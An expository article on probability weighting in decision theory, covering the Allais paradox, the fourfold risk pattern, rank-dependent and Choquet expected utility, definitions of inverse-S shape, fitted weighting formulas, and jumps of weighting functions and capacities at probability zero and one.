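# Inverse S-shaped probability weighting and discontinuities at probability zero and one

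## Background: utilities, decision weights and ranks

Probability weighting is the hypothesis that people choosing among gambles multiply the value of each possible outcome by a decision weight, which can be larger or smaller than the outcome's probability. A weighting function w, which increases from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1, converts probabilities into these weights. Many experiments have found an inverse S-shaped function, which is steep near both ends and shallow in the middle. Theorists also use a simpler version, a straight line with jumps at zero and one, so that an outcome's weight rises abruptly when it becomes possible and again when it becomes certain. Both versions were developed in response to problems with an older theory that uses the probabilities themselves as weights.

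### Expected utility and the Allais choices

A lottery is a list of outcomes with known probabilities that sum to one. Its expected value is the sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This is a poor guide to what people will pay, as the St. Petersburg lottery made plain in the eighteenth century. That lottery pays 2 dollars with probability 1/2, 4 dollars with probability 1/4, 8 dollars with probability 1/8 and so on, so every further prize on the list adds a dollar to the expected value. Yet people usually offer no more than about 4 dollars for it, according to Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*. Daniel Bernoulli's remedy was to replace each sum of money by its utility before taking the average. If u(x) is the utility of x, a lottery that yields x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on has the expected utility

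p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Bernoulli used the logarithm for u, which makes the St. Petersburg lottery worth 4 dollars even though its list of prizes is endless.

In expected utility theory, a person's attitude to risk depends only on the curvature of the utility function u. A person with a concave u, which flattens as money increases, prefers a sure sum to a lottery with the same expected value. Probabilities enter only as multipliers, so expected utility is linear in them. If a lottery pays either x or nothing, raising the chance of winning by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (u(x) − u(0)), whether the chance goes from 0 to 1%, from 50 to 51% or from 99 to 100%.

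John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility theory its first axioms in 1947. Later writers traced the theory's linearity in probabilities to the independence axiom, and Mongin (2018) gives a standard form of it in *The Allais Paradox*. A person who prefers one lottery to another must still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions, because the added part is the same in both mixtures.

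The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices to challenge this idea. In *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*, Allais (1953) used sums of 100 million and 500 million francs; the usual version today uses 1 million and 5 million dollars.

| | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A sure million on offer | 1 million for certain | 5 million with probability 0.10, 1 million with 0.89, nothing with 0.01 |
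| No sure million on offer | 1 million with probability 0.11, otherwise nothing | 5 million with probability 0.10, otherwise nothing |

People typically choose the sure million when it is available and the 10% chance of 5 million when it is not. No utility function allows both choices under expected utility. With u(0) = 0, preferring the sure million means u(1M) > 0.10 u(5M) + 0.89 u(1M), which simplifies to 0.11 u(1M) > 0.10 u(5M). Preferring the 10% chance of 5 million means the opposite, 0.11 u(1M) < 0.10 u(5M).

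Independence is the axiom that gives way, as Mongin shows by rewriting the four lotteries. Imagine a ticket that pays 5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. In both rows of the table the person has an 11% chance of getting either a million or this ticket, depending on the lottery chosen. The other 89% holds a million in the upper row and nothing in the lower one, but within each row it is the same for both lotteries. It should therefore not affect the choice, and for many people it does. (The rewriting assumes that people treat a lottery over lotteries as equal to the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities.)

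Allais meant this as an argument about what a rational and very prudent person may choose. Economists did not generally read it as an empirical refutation until the late 1970s. The empirical effect is less robust than its fame suggests. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* and judged the effect fragile. It tends to appear when payoffs are high and hypothetical, when the middle outcome is close to the highest, and when the experimenter presents each lottery as a plain list of probabilities rather than in several stages.

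Allais's pattern also appears with smaller prizes, including real ones. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave choices of the same structure to 156 money managers, with prizes of $25,000 and $75,000 that depended on the next day's move in the Dow Jones index, and 53% violated independence in Allais's direction. With prizes of $10 and $30 that depended on a football game, 46% of 98 Stanford students did so, and the experimenters paid a randomly selected tenth of the students according to one of their choices.

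### The fourfold pattern

The same article contains the other fact that expected utility has trouble with. Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students for three one-hour sessions each. A computer showed a lottery next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the lottery and each amount; a second, finer set of seven then narrowed the range. The midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest refused served as the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that is exactly as good as the lottery. These are the medians, in dollars, for lotteries with one outcome other than zero:

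| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning 100 | 14 (expected value 5) | 78 (expected value 95) |
| Losing 100 | −8 (expected value −5) | −84 (expected value −95) |

People in this experiment seek risk when a gain is unlikely and avoid it when a gain is likely. With losses they do the opposite. They would pay more than the expected loss to remove a small risk, and they gamble to escape a loss that is nearly certain. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. Their answers were noisy (the correlation between a student's answers to the same question in different sessions averaged only 0.55), and they received a flat fee whatever they chose. But Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, list several other studies with the same result, including an experiment in China where the real stakes exceeded the subjects' normal monthly income and the subjects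 were extremely risk-seeking for unlikely gains.

A utility function u that is concave in some regions and convex in others, as Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed in 1948, does not explain the pattern. Tversky and Wakker object that the pattern appears over a wide range of payoffs, so the concave and convex regions would have to overlap. In fact, no increasing utility function, whatever its curvature, can reproduce the students' median valuations under expected utility. The students valued a 50% chance of 100 dollars at 36 dollars, so u(36) = 0.5 u(100). They valued a 90% chance of 50 dollars at 37, so u(37) = 0.9 u(50). Since u(37) must be more than u(36), u(50) must be at least 0.55 u(100). They valued a 10% chance of 50 dollars at 9, so u(9) must be at least 0.055 u(100). But they valued a 5% chance of 100 dollars at 14, as the table shows, so u(14) = 0.05 u(100). This would make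 u(9) greater than u(14), which is impossible if u is increasing. These are group medians, however, and need not describe any individual student.

If utility is roughly linear over such modest sums, the figures for gains directly give decision weights of about 0.14 for a probability of 0.05 and about 0.78 for a probability of 0.95.

### Why each probability cannot have its own weight

The obvious way to build this into a theory is to replace each p in the expected utility formula with w(p), so that the value of a lottery becomes w(p₁)u(x₁) + … + w(pₙ)u(xₙ). Psychologists used formulas like this from the late 1940s on, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's original prospect theory, published in 1979, used one for most purposes.

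It fails a test that hardly anyone wants to give up. One lottery *stochastically dominates* another if, for every amount x, it offers at least as high a probability of getting x or more. A sensible theory should never value the dominated lottery more highly. Now take the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to their students' choices over gains,

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61,

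which gives w(0.05) = 0.132 and w(0.10) = 0.186. With linear utility, a 10% chance of 100 dollars is worth 18.6. Make it slightly worse, by paying 99 dollars instead of 100 in half of the winning cases. There are now two prizes with a probability of 5% each, and the formula yields 0.132 × 100 + 0.132 × 99 = 26.3. Taking away a dollar has raised the value by more than seven.

Wakker's 1989 paper shows that this problem arises with any increasing, nonlinear weighting function w. Each outcome can be drawn as a column whose height is the payoff and whose width is the weight of its probability. When the tallest column is lowered until it meets the next one, the two outcomes merge and their combined width jumps from w(p₁) + w(p₂) to w(p₁ + p₂). If the new width is larger, the total rises even though a payoff has fallen. If it is smaller, raising the lower column to the height of the taller one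 reduces the total. The problem disappears only if the widths always add up, which for an increasing w means w(p) = p. Diecidue and Wakker (2001), in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They show that if each weight depends only on its own probability and the weights of every lottery sum to one, the model reduces to expected utility.

Kahneman and Tversky had seen the problem, and in 1979 they addressed it with an editing phase, in which people discard dominated lotteries before evaluating the rest. John Quiggin, then a civil servant in Canberra working on an honours thesis, changed the formula instead. In *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty* (2022), Quiggin recalls that he arrived at this change while trying to correct a faulty weighting model that Jagdish Handa had published in 1977.

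### Weights that depend on rank

Quiggin thought that two equally probable outcomes need not deserve the same weight. He imagined a worker whose annual income is equally likely to be any amount, to the cent, between 20,000.01 and 21,000 dollars, and who also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning a job that pays a million a year. Any particular income in the ordinary range has the same probability as the million. Most people would still give the million more attention than they give 20,439.72 dollars, because it ranks highest among the possible outcomes.

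Rank-dependent utility, the theory that came out of this, applies w to the probability of getting an outcome *or anything better*, and takes differences. Order the outcomes from best to worst, x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ. The decision weight of xⱼ is

πⱼ = w(p₁ + … + pⱼ) − w(p₁ + … + pⱼ₋₁),

and the value of the lottery is π₁u(x₁) + … + πₙu(xₙ). Take a lottery that Diecidue and Wakker use, with outcomes of 30, 20 and 10 dollars at a probability of 1/3 each, and apply the curve fitted above:

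| Outcome | Probability of this or better | w of that probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1/3 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| 20 | 2/3 | 0.513 | 0.513 − 0.336 = 0.177 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0.513 = 0.487 |

With linear utility, the lottery is worth 0.336 × 30 + 0.177 × 20 + 0.487 × 10 = 18.49 dollars, compared with an expected value of 20 dollars. Each outcome has probability 1/3, but the middle outcome's decision weight is only about half that, and the worst outcome's is nearly half of the total weight.

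The formula simplifies for the best and worst outcomes. If the best outcome has probability p, its weight is w(p), because no outcome is better. If the worst outcome has probability p, the others together have probability 1 − p and weight w(1 − p), which leaves a weight of 1 − w(1 − p) for the worst. A function that lies above the diagonal near zero therefore overweights an unlikely best outcome, and one that lies below the diagonal near one overweights an unlikely worst outcome. One can also transform the probability of "this outcome or worse", as Quiggin does. Every lottery keeps its value if w is replaced by its *dual*, the function p ↦ 1 − w(1 − p).

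Because the differences add up to w(1) − w(0), the weights always sum to one. The formula also respects stochastic dominance, which becomes visible if one collects the terms in another way:

u(xₙ) + w(p₁)[u(x₁) − u(x₂)] + w(p₁ + p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₃)] + … + w(p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁)[u(xₙ₋₁) − u(xₙ)].

Each bracket is positive and is multiplied by w of the probability of doing at least that well, so raising any of those probabilities cannot lower the sum. The lottery with prizes of 100 and 99 dollars now has a value of 0.132 × 100 + 0.054 × 99 = 18.5, just under the 18.6 of the lottery that dominates it.

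Diecidue and Wakker interpret decision weights as the attention a person gives to each outcome. Suppose a pessimist gives the outcomes 30, 20 and 10 the weights 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If the 20 changes to 0, the 10 becomes the middle outcome and its weight drops from 1/2 to 1/3, although neither the 10 nor its probability has changed.

This freedom is enough for the Allais choices. Put them into the formula, again with u(0) = 0. Taking the sure million means [1 − w(0.99) + w(0.10)] u(1M) > w(0.10) u(5M), and going for the 5 million in the other choice means w(0.10) u(5M) > w(0.11) u(1M). Together they require

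1 − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10).

The increase in probability from 99% to 100% must carry more weight than the increase from 10% to 11%. On the fitted curve it carries about ten times as much, 0.088 against 0.009. Tversky and Kahneman claim a good fit only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so the 0.088 is an extrapolation. A weighting function with a jump at probability one can also satisfy the inequality, even if it is not curved.

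### Capacities and Choquet expected utility

Most uncertain prospects come without stated probabilities. An *act* assigns an outcome to each of several events, such as the possible winners of a horse race, and the decision maker may have no probabilities for these events. David Schmeidler found a counterpart of the rank-dependent formula for this setting. It uses a *capacity*, a function W that assigns 0 to the impossible event, 1 to the certain event, and to every event at least as large a number as to any event it contains. A capacity need not be additive, so W(A or B) can differ from W(A) + W(B) even when A and B exclude each other. A probability measure is a capacity for which the two are always equal in that case.

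Schmeidler (1989) derived Choquet expected utility from a weakened independence axiom, which applies only among acts that rank the states of the world in the same order. In this theory, the weight of an outcome is the capacity of the event "this outcome or better" minus the capacity of the event "strictly better". Wakker (2001), in *Testing and Characterizing Properties of Nonadditive Measures*, describes the weight of an event as its marginal contribution to the events with better outcomes.

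Suppose exactly one of three horses, A, B and C, will win a race. Let W(A) = 0.3, W(B) = W(C) = 0.2, W(A or B) = 0.6 and W(A or C) = W(B or C) = 0.5. A bet pays 30 dollars if A wins, 20 if B wins and 10 if C wins. The weights are 0.3 for the 30, 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 for the 20 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for the 10, so with linear utility the bet is worth 19 dollars. If the payments for A and C are swapped, the weights become 0.2 for the 30, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the 20 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the 10, and the bet is worth 17 dollars. A win for A therefore has a weight of 0.3 when it brings the best payment and 0.5 when it brings the worst.

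Suppose probabilities are available. Let P be the probability measure and let W(E) = w(P(E)) for every event E. The capacity of "xⱼ or better" is then w(p₁ + … + pⱼ), and the Choquet weights equal the rank-dependent ones, so the two theories agree. Conversely, Wakker (1990), in *Under Stochastic Dominance Choquet-Expected Utility and Anticipated Utility Are Identical*, proves that with known probabilities a person who follows Choquet expected utility and respects stochastic dominance must have a capacity of this form ("anticipated utility" was Quiggin's first name for his theory). If A and B are equally probable, a prize on A and the same prize on B are the same lottery, so each dominates the other and W(A) must equal W(B). The capacity therefore depends on an event only through its probability, and by dominance it does not fall as the probability rises. In the horse race, where W(A) is 0.3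 and W(B) is 0.2, such a person could not regard A and B as equally likely. Wakker deliberately left continuity out of his definition, so w may jump at zero and at one.

A single function w for all outcomes still fits the figures for losses poorly. If w(0.95) is 0.78, a 5% chance of losing 100 dollars should have a weight of 1 − 0.78 = 0.22. With linear utility, it should then be as bad as a sure loss of 22 dollars, but the students judged it to be as bad as a sure loss of 8. Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992, therefore divides outcomes into gains and losses relative to a reference point. It applies one weighting function to the probability of "this gain or better" and another to the probability of "this loss or worse", then adds the two results. Rank-dependent utility is the special case in which the function for losses is the dual of the function for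 gains.

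## What "inverse S-shaped" means

A person who overweights unlikely best and worst outcomes has a weighting function w that lies above the diagonal near zero and below it near one. Between a small probability p and 1 − p the weight then rises by less than the probability does, so the average slope of w over that stretch,

[w(1 − p) − w(p)] / (1 − 2p),

is less than 1. For the weights derived from the students' valuations, 0.14 at a probability of 0.05 and 0.78 at 0.95, the average slope is 2.8 over the first five percentage points, 0.71 over the next ninety and 4.4 over the last five.

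A probability weighting function can overweight unlikely best and worst outcomes without having the smooth curve that most people picture when they hear "inverse S". One example is the function that connects (0, 0), (0.1, 0.20), (0.4, 0.35), (0.5, 0.45), (0.9, 0.70) and (1, 1) with straight lines. It overweights both extremes, and its average slope between 0.1 and 0.9 is only 0.63. But it is not first concave and then convex, because that would require the slope to fall up to some point and rise from there on. Its slope starts at 2, falls to 0.5, rises to 1, falls to 0.63 and ends at 3.

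### Three definitions

Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, calls a function *regressive* if it crosses the diagonal from above, with w(p) > p up to some probability and w(p) < p beyond it. This property concerns the level of the weights. With linear utility, it is enough to produce the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes.

Another property concerns how the slope changes. Wakker calls a function *cavex* if it is concave for unlikely events and convex for likely ones, where a straight stretch counts as both. (Prelec's word for this is "s-shaped", without the "inverse", and older papers often use it for the same curve.)

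Tversky and Wakker proposed *bounded subadditivity*, which compares steps in probability of equal length. It consists of two inequalities:

- Lower subadditivity: w(q) ≥ w(p + q) − w(p) whenever p + q ≤ 1 − ε.
- Upper subadditivity: 1 − w(1 − q) ≥ w(p + q) − w(p) whenever p ≥ ε′.

A step in probability of length q must have at least as much weight when it starts at zero or ends at one as when it lies in between. On Tversky and Kahneman's fitted curve for gains, the weight is 0.132 for the step from 0 to 5%, 0.025 for the step from 45 to 50%, and 0.207 for the step from 95 to 100%. The Allais choices require the strict form of upper subadditivity with q = 0.01 and p = 0.10, which means that the step from 99 to 100% has more weight than the step from 10 to 11%.

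The boundary constants ε and ε′ keep the middle step away from the opposite end of the scale. If both were zero, lower subadditivity would require w(q) ≥ 1 − w(1 − q), and upper subadditivity would require w(q) ≤ 1 − w(1 − q). The two sides would then be equal for every q, so w(0.5) would be exactly 0.5, but the usual estimates are lower.

Subadditivity is defined relative to these constants, which are chosen first. The original article mistakenly called w subadditive if *there exist* constants for which the inequalities hold. Wakker (1998), in *A Correction of Tversky, Amos & Peter P. Wakker (1995)*, pointed out that every weighting function meets that definition, because with ε = ε′ = 1 the inequalities cover only the cases p + q ≤ 0 and p ≥ 1, where they hold trivially. Wakker recommends 0.10 for both constants.

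With those constants, none of the three properties follows from the other two. Each row of this table describes a function made of straight lines from (0, 0) through the listed points to (1, 1):

| Points | Crosses the diagonal from above | Subadditive (constants 0.10) | Cavex |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.09), (0.9, 0.57) | no | yes | yes |
| (0.2, 0.22), (0.8, 0.40) | yes | no | yes |
| (0.1, 0.20), (0.4, 0.35), (0.5, 0.45), (0.9, 0.70) | yes | yes | no |

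The function in the top row is steeper at both ends than in the middle, but always lies below the diagonal. A person with this function gives a 10% chance of the best outcome a weight of only 0.09, and would not buy lottery tickets unless utility were convex. Abdellaoui, l'Haridon and Zank (2009), in *Separating Curvature and Elevation*, stress that a curve can have the inverse-S bend and still lie entirely below or entirely above the diagonal. They add that overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones does not imply diminishing sensitivity, the tendency to respond less to changes in probability the further it is from zero and one.

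In the middle row, subadditivity fails because the step from 0.8 to 0.9 has a weight of 0.30, compared with 0.11 for the step from 0 to 0.1. The function becomes steep well before certainty. Raising ε to 0.20 would exclude this comparison and the function would count as subadditive, so a claim of subadditivity means little without its constants. The bottom row is the example from the start of this section. Its slope rises to 1 in the middle, which breaks the cavex pattern, but both ends are steep enough to satisfy the two inequalities.

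Subadditivity does follow from a stronger kind of crossing. Prelec calls a function *strongly regressive* if it crosses every increasing power function pᶜ from above, not just the diagonal. He proves that such a function is subadditive, but the boundary constant in his proof for the lower inequality depends on the point where w crosses the diagonal, typically around one third. The proof covers only steps that end below that point.

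### Tests that do not depend on utility

One can test each of these properties through choices, without first measuring the utility function. To do this, one changes two lotteries so that the same difference in utility appears on both sides and cancels.

A test of upper subadditivity starts with a small prize z and a large prize Z, chosen so that a person is indifferent between an 80% chance of z and a 50% chance of Z. Each lottery then gains a 20% chance of z in place of a 20% chance of nothing. The first becomes z for certain, and the second becomes a 50% chance of Z, a 20% chance of z and a 30% chance of nothing. With u(0) = 0, the change adds [1 − w(0.8)]u(z) to the value of the first lottery and [w(0.7) − w(0.5)]u(z) to the value of the second. Since u(z) is positive, the person prefers the sure prize exactly when raising the probability from 80 to 100% adds more weight than raising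 it from 50 to 70%.

The test for lower subadditivity creates a new best outcome instead of certainty. In Tversky and Wakker's example, a person is indifferent between 40 dollars for certain and a lottery that pays 100 dollars with probability 0.50, 40 dollars with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Moving five percentage points of probability from 40 to 100 dollars turns the sure 40 into a 95% chance of 40 and a 5% chance of 100, and turns the lottery into a 55% chance of 100. The first option gains w(0.05)[u(100) − u(40)] in value and the second gains [w(0.55) − w(0.50)][u(100) − u(40)], so a person who satisfies lower subadditivity must like the first option at least as much as the second after the change. Assuming that w is continuous, Tversky and Wakker prove that these two preference conditions, applied to all prizes and all probabilities that the constants permit, are equivalent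 to bounded subadditivity.

Wakker extended the method to concavity and convexity. Suppose a person is indifferent between a 20% chance of 10,000 dollars and a 10% chance of 25,000 dollars. Add a 40% chance of 10,000 dollars to both. The safer lottery now offers 10,000 with a probability of 60%, and the riskier one offers 25,000 with 10% and 10,000 with 40%. The safer lottery has gained [w(0.6) − w(0.2)]u(10,000) and the riskier one [w(0.5) − w(0.1)]u(10,000). The safer lottery comes out ahead if

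w(0.6) − w(0.5) > w(0.2) − w(0.1).

Wakker calls a person *pessimistic* if they never move towards the riskier lottery after such an addition, and *optimistic* if they never move towards the safer one. If w and utility are continuous, a person is pessimistic for all prizes and probabilities exactly when w is convex, and optimistic for all of them exactly when w is concave. A cavex w with its turning point at b corresponds to optimism when the chance of winning something stays below b even after the addition, and to pessimism when the chance of the largest prize already exceeds b before it.

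Experimenters usually give people both choices and count those who switch, rather than looking for exact indifference. Switching from the riskier lottery before the addition to the safer one after it is evidence that w is steeper at higher probabilities. In Colin Camerer's 1989 experiment, which used the numbers above, nine of the 30 participants switched in that direction, one switched in the other and 20 did not switch. Chris Starmer's 1992 test with 124 students added an 80% chance of the smaller prize, which made the safer option a certainty. The share who chose that option fell from 65% to 46%. This was a significant violation of upper subadditivity, and it shows that the certainty effect, though common, does not always occur.

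Upper subadditivity is the special case of pessimism in which the added probability makes the smaller prize certain. Allais's choices belong to this case, so they show that people weight the last step to certainty heavily, but not that w is convex over a whole range.

It is harder to test whether the function crosses the diagonal, because this requires comparing a weight with a number rather than with another weight. The experimenter can build the necessary scale from a chain of indifferences. If a person is indifferent both before and after the shift in the test for lower subadditivity, the two steps have equal weight. The experimenter can therefore find a sequence of probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, in which every step adds as much weight as the step from zero to p₁, and adjust p₁ until the fifth step, say, ends at certainty. Each step then has a weight of 1/5. If p₁ turns out to be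 0.12, then w(0.12) = 0.20 and the function lies above the diagonal there. Tversky and Wakker use sequences of this kind in a proof.

### Measuring the departure from expected utility

Bounded subadditivity is a yes-or-no property. To measure its strength, Tversky and Wakker take the amount by which each inequality exceeds equality:

D(p, q) = w(p) + w(q) − w(p + q)

D′(p, q) = 1 − w(1 − q) + w(p) − w(p + q).

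The index d is the average of D over all pairs with p + q ≤ 1 − ε, and d′ is the average of D′ over all pairs with p ≥ ε′. A third index, s = 1 − d − d′, measures sensitivity to changes in probability. Under expected utility, d and d′ are zero and s is 1.

The indices have a simple meaning if w is a straight line, w(p) = a + bp, everywhere except close to the ends. Substituting this into the formulas gives D = a and D′ = 1 − a − b, whatever p and q are. If we extend the line to both edges of the graph, d is its height above 0 on the left, d′ is its distance below 1 on the right, and s is its slope b. If w itself follows the line all the way to the ends, d and d′ are the sizes of its jumps at 0 and 1.

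For games of chance with known probabilities, Amos Tversky and Craig Fox estimated medians of 0.07 for d, 0.16 for d′ and 0.76 for the slope s across three studies. (The medians need not add up to one.) The median slopes in the individual studies were 0.81, 0.75 and 0.72, and in one study 38 of 40 people had an s below 1. In all three studies, d′ was larger than d, so the change from nearly certain to certain had more impact than the change from impossible to just possible.

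An s of 0.76 means that people respond to changes in intermediate probabilities about three quarters as strongly as expected utility requires. The weaker response could come with a jump at each end of the curve or with a gradual bend, and s does not distinguish between the two. It also does not determine how high the curve lies. The function in the top row of the table, for example, has an s well below 1 and never reaches the diagonal.

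### Formulas for the curve

Most researchers estimate w by choosing a formula and fitting its parameters. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) chose the formula from the previous section because it has only one parameter, γ, allows both a concave and a convex region, and does not force w(0.5) to be 0.5. At γ = 1 the curve is the diagonal. Lowering γ bends the curve more and also lowers its middle, so γ controls both curvature and height, which may vary separately between people. The median estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, so the curves cross the diagonal at about 0.34 and 0.38. When γ is very small, the formula is no longer an increasing function. At γ = 0.25, it gives a weight of 0.101 to a probability of 0.1 but only 0.099 to a probability of 0.3.

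Prelec instead derived a formula from an axiom. He started from the *common-ratio effect*, another of Allais's observations. A person may prefer 100,000 dollars for certain to a coin toss for 300,000, and yet prefer one chance in a million of 300,000 to two chances in a million of 100,000, although the ratio of the probabilities is the same. Suppose someone is indifferent within each of these pairs:

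- 10,000 dollars for certain, or a 1/2 chance of 30,000
- a 1/2 chance of 10,000, or a 1/6 chance of 30,000

Under expected utility the last probability would have to be 1/4. Prelec's axiom, *compound invariance*, requires the same pattern of departure when winning takes N independent successes in a row, which raises each probability to the power N. For two successes, if the smaller prize is changed to an amount x such that x for certain is as good as a 1/4 chance of 30,000, then a 1/4 chance of x must be as good as a 1/36 chance of 30,000. In general, write (x, p) for a chance p of winning x, and ~ for indifference. If (x, p) ~ (y, q) and (x, r) ~ (y, s), then (x′, pᴺ) ~ (y′, qᴺ) implies (x′, rᴺ) ~ (y′, sᴺ).

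Logarithms show why this restricts w so strongly. Let t = −ln p and v(t) = −ln w(p). The two indifferences at the start mean that w(p)/w(q) = w(r)/w(s), which is an equality between two differences in v. Raising all the probabilities to the power N multiplies every t by N. The axiom therefore requires equal differences in v to remain equal when every t is multiplied by the same number. Power functions have this property, and the condition w(1) = 1 rules out the alternatives. This leaves v(t) = βt^α, or

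w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

The same argument leads from constant relative risk aversion to a power function for utility. If the common-ratio effect also occurs at all probabilities, α must be between 0 and 1. The person in the example has an α of about 0.73.

A smaller α makes the curve more bent, and as α approaches 0 the curve flattens out everywhere except near the ends. A larger β lowers the curve. The curve crosses the diagonal at exp(−β^(1/(1−α))). When β = 1, every curve in the family crosses at 1/e, or about 0.37, where it also changes from concave to convex and has slope α.

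Prelec obtains β = 1 from a further axiom, *diagonal concavity*, under which w is concave wherever it lies above the diagonal and convex wherever it lies below. In his example, the axiom rules out the choices of a person who holds ten tickets for a 100,000-dollar sweepstakes and refuses to trade one ticket for a 10% chance of 50 dollars, agrees to trade two for a 20% chance, but refuses to trade all ten for 50 dollars in hand. Prelec finds this pattern only "faintly implausible", which is weak support for a universal crossing point. The published estimates he collected do have crossing points between 0.30 and 0.39, but these are averages or describe typical subjects, and individuals vary far more. When Abdellaoui and colleagues fitted curves for gains to each of 61 students separately, the middle half of the crossing points ran from 0.15 to 0.51.

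The *log-odds* formula, which William Goldstein and Hillel Einhorn introduced in 1987, has two parameters from the start:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

For this weighting function, plotting the logarithm of w/(1 − w) against the logarithm of p/(1 − p) gives a straight line with slope γ and intercept ln δ. Researchers usually read γ as curvature, or how well a person discriminates between probabilities, and δ as elevation, or how attractive the person finds that kind of gambling. The two are not fully separate, because γ also affects where the curve crosses the diagonal unless δ = 1. The curve crosses where the odds p/(1 − p) equal δ^(1/(1−γ)). With δ = 0.77, lowering γ from 0.69 to 0.50 moves the crossing point from p = 0.30 to p = 0.37.

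Abdellaoui and colleagues designed a formula with two parameters, c and γ, that can each change without affecting the other. It sets w(p) = c^(1−γ)p^γ up to c and w(p) = 1 − (1 − c)^(1−γ)(1 − p)^γ above it. The curve meets the diagonal at c with slope γ.

The choice of formula matters most near the ends. This table compares Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains, the Prelec curve with α = 0.65 and β = 1 that Prelec plotted against earlier estimates, and the log-odds curve that Tversky and Fox fitted, with γ = 0.69 and δ = 0.77:

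| Curve | Crossing point | Weight of one in a million | Weight of 0.05 | Weight of 0.50 | Weight of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 0.34 | 0.0002 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Prelec | 0.37 | 0.0040 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Log-odds | 0.30 | 0.00006 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.85 |

The three weights differ by only a few hundredths at a probability of one half, but at one in a million the largest is about seventy times the smallest. Few experiments test such small probabilities, so the weights there come almost entirely from the formula. All three curves are continuous, and their slopes grow without limit as the probability approaches zero or one. Prelec's curve is close to a jump at zero, since raising the probability from zero to one in a million increases the weight by 0.0040, while raising it to two in a million adds only another 0.0008.

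## What a jump at zero or one is

Prelec's curve is steep near zero, but the weight still approaches zero as the probability does. With a weighting function that jumps at zero, every positive probability, however small, has at least some fixed positive weight, and only probability zero has weight zero.

### Jumps of a weighting function

Because w increases with p, it has a limit at each end of the scale. The lower jump λ is the limit of w(p) as p falls to zero. The upper jump γ is 1 minus the limit of w(p) as p rises to one. From here on, γ stands for this jump, not the parameter of the fitted curves. The function is continuous at zero if λ = 0 and at one if γ = 0.

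A simple function with both jumps has w(0) = 0, w(1) = 1 and w(p) = 0.07 + 0.77p in between. Its lower jump is 0.07 and its upper jump is 0.16, the same as the medians that Tversky and Fox estimated for d and d′. With linear utility, a person with this function prefers any chance of 2,000 dollars, however small, to 100 dollars for certain, because even a chance of one in a trillion is worth 0.07 × 2,000 = 140 dollars. The same person prefers 100 dollars for certain to any chance of 110 dollars short of certainty, because such a chance is worth less than 0.84 × 110 = 92.40 dollars. An optional axiom in Prelec's paper, *boundary continuity*, rules out both attitudes. It requires that, for any two prizes, a small enough chance of the larger one is worse than the smaller one for certain, and a large enough chance, still short of certainty, is better.

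A function that is first concave and then convex can jump only at zero or one. *New class of distortion risk measures and their tail asymptotics* (2015) points out that a concave distortion function (actuaries' term for a weighting function) can jump only at zero and a convex one only at one. A jump further along a concave function would be steeper than everything before it, but a concave function's slope never increases.

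A lower jump can make a lottery's value infinite when there is no limit to how good the outcomes can be. With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, the St. Petersburg lottery is worth 4 dollars, and Prelec's curve with exponent 0.65 raises this only to about 6. With any lower jump, the value becomes infinite, because each doubling of the prize adds the same amount of utility and the weight of that addition never falls below λ. *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) states more generally that an endpoint jump makes the Choquet integral infinite if the outcomes are unbounded in the relevant direction. A theory with jumps therefore needs bounded utility or a restriction on the lotteries it covers.

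### Jumps of a capacity

When events have no stated probabilities, one can define continuity with sequences of events instead of values of p. Van Oosten and Wang (2025) do this for capacities in *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source*. Their conditions cover all increasing and decreasing sequences of events, but only two kinds matter for the endpoints. A capacity jumps at the impossible event if, for some sequence of ever smaller events with no state common to all of them, the capacities stay above a fixed positive number. It jumps at the certain event if, for some sequence of ever larger events that together include every state, the capacities stay below a fixed number less than 1.

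Suppose a number between 0 and 1 is drawn at random, with a uniform distribution P. Let Aₙ be the event that it lies strictly between 0 and 1/n. No number belongs to all of these events, so they shrink to the impossible event as n grows. If W(E) = w(P(E)), with the function w from above, then W(Aₙ) = 0.07 + 0.77/n for n of 2 or more, which stays above 0.07. A ticket that pays 1,000 dollars on Aₙ is therefore worth more than 70 dollars for every n, although whichever number is drawn, the tickets pay nothing from some n onwards. The complements of these events grow to the certain event, and their capacities approach 0.84.

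Every capacity on a finite set of states is continuous in this sense. A shrinking sequence of events can lose states only finitely many times, so if it shrinks to the impossible event, it reaches that event after finitely many steps, and the capacity is then exactly zero. On such a set, "discontinuity" can therefore only mean a failure of additivity of fixed size at the boundary.

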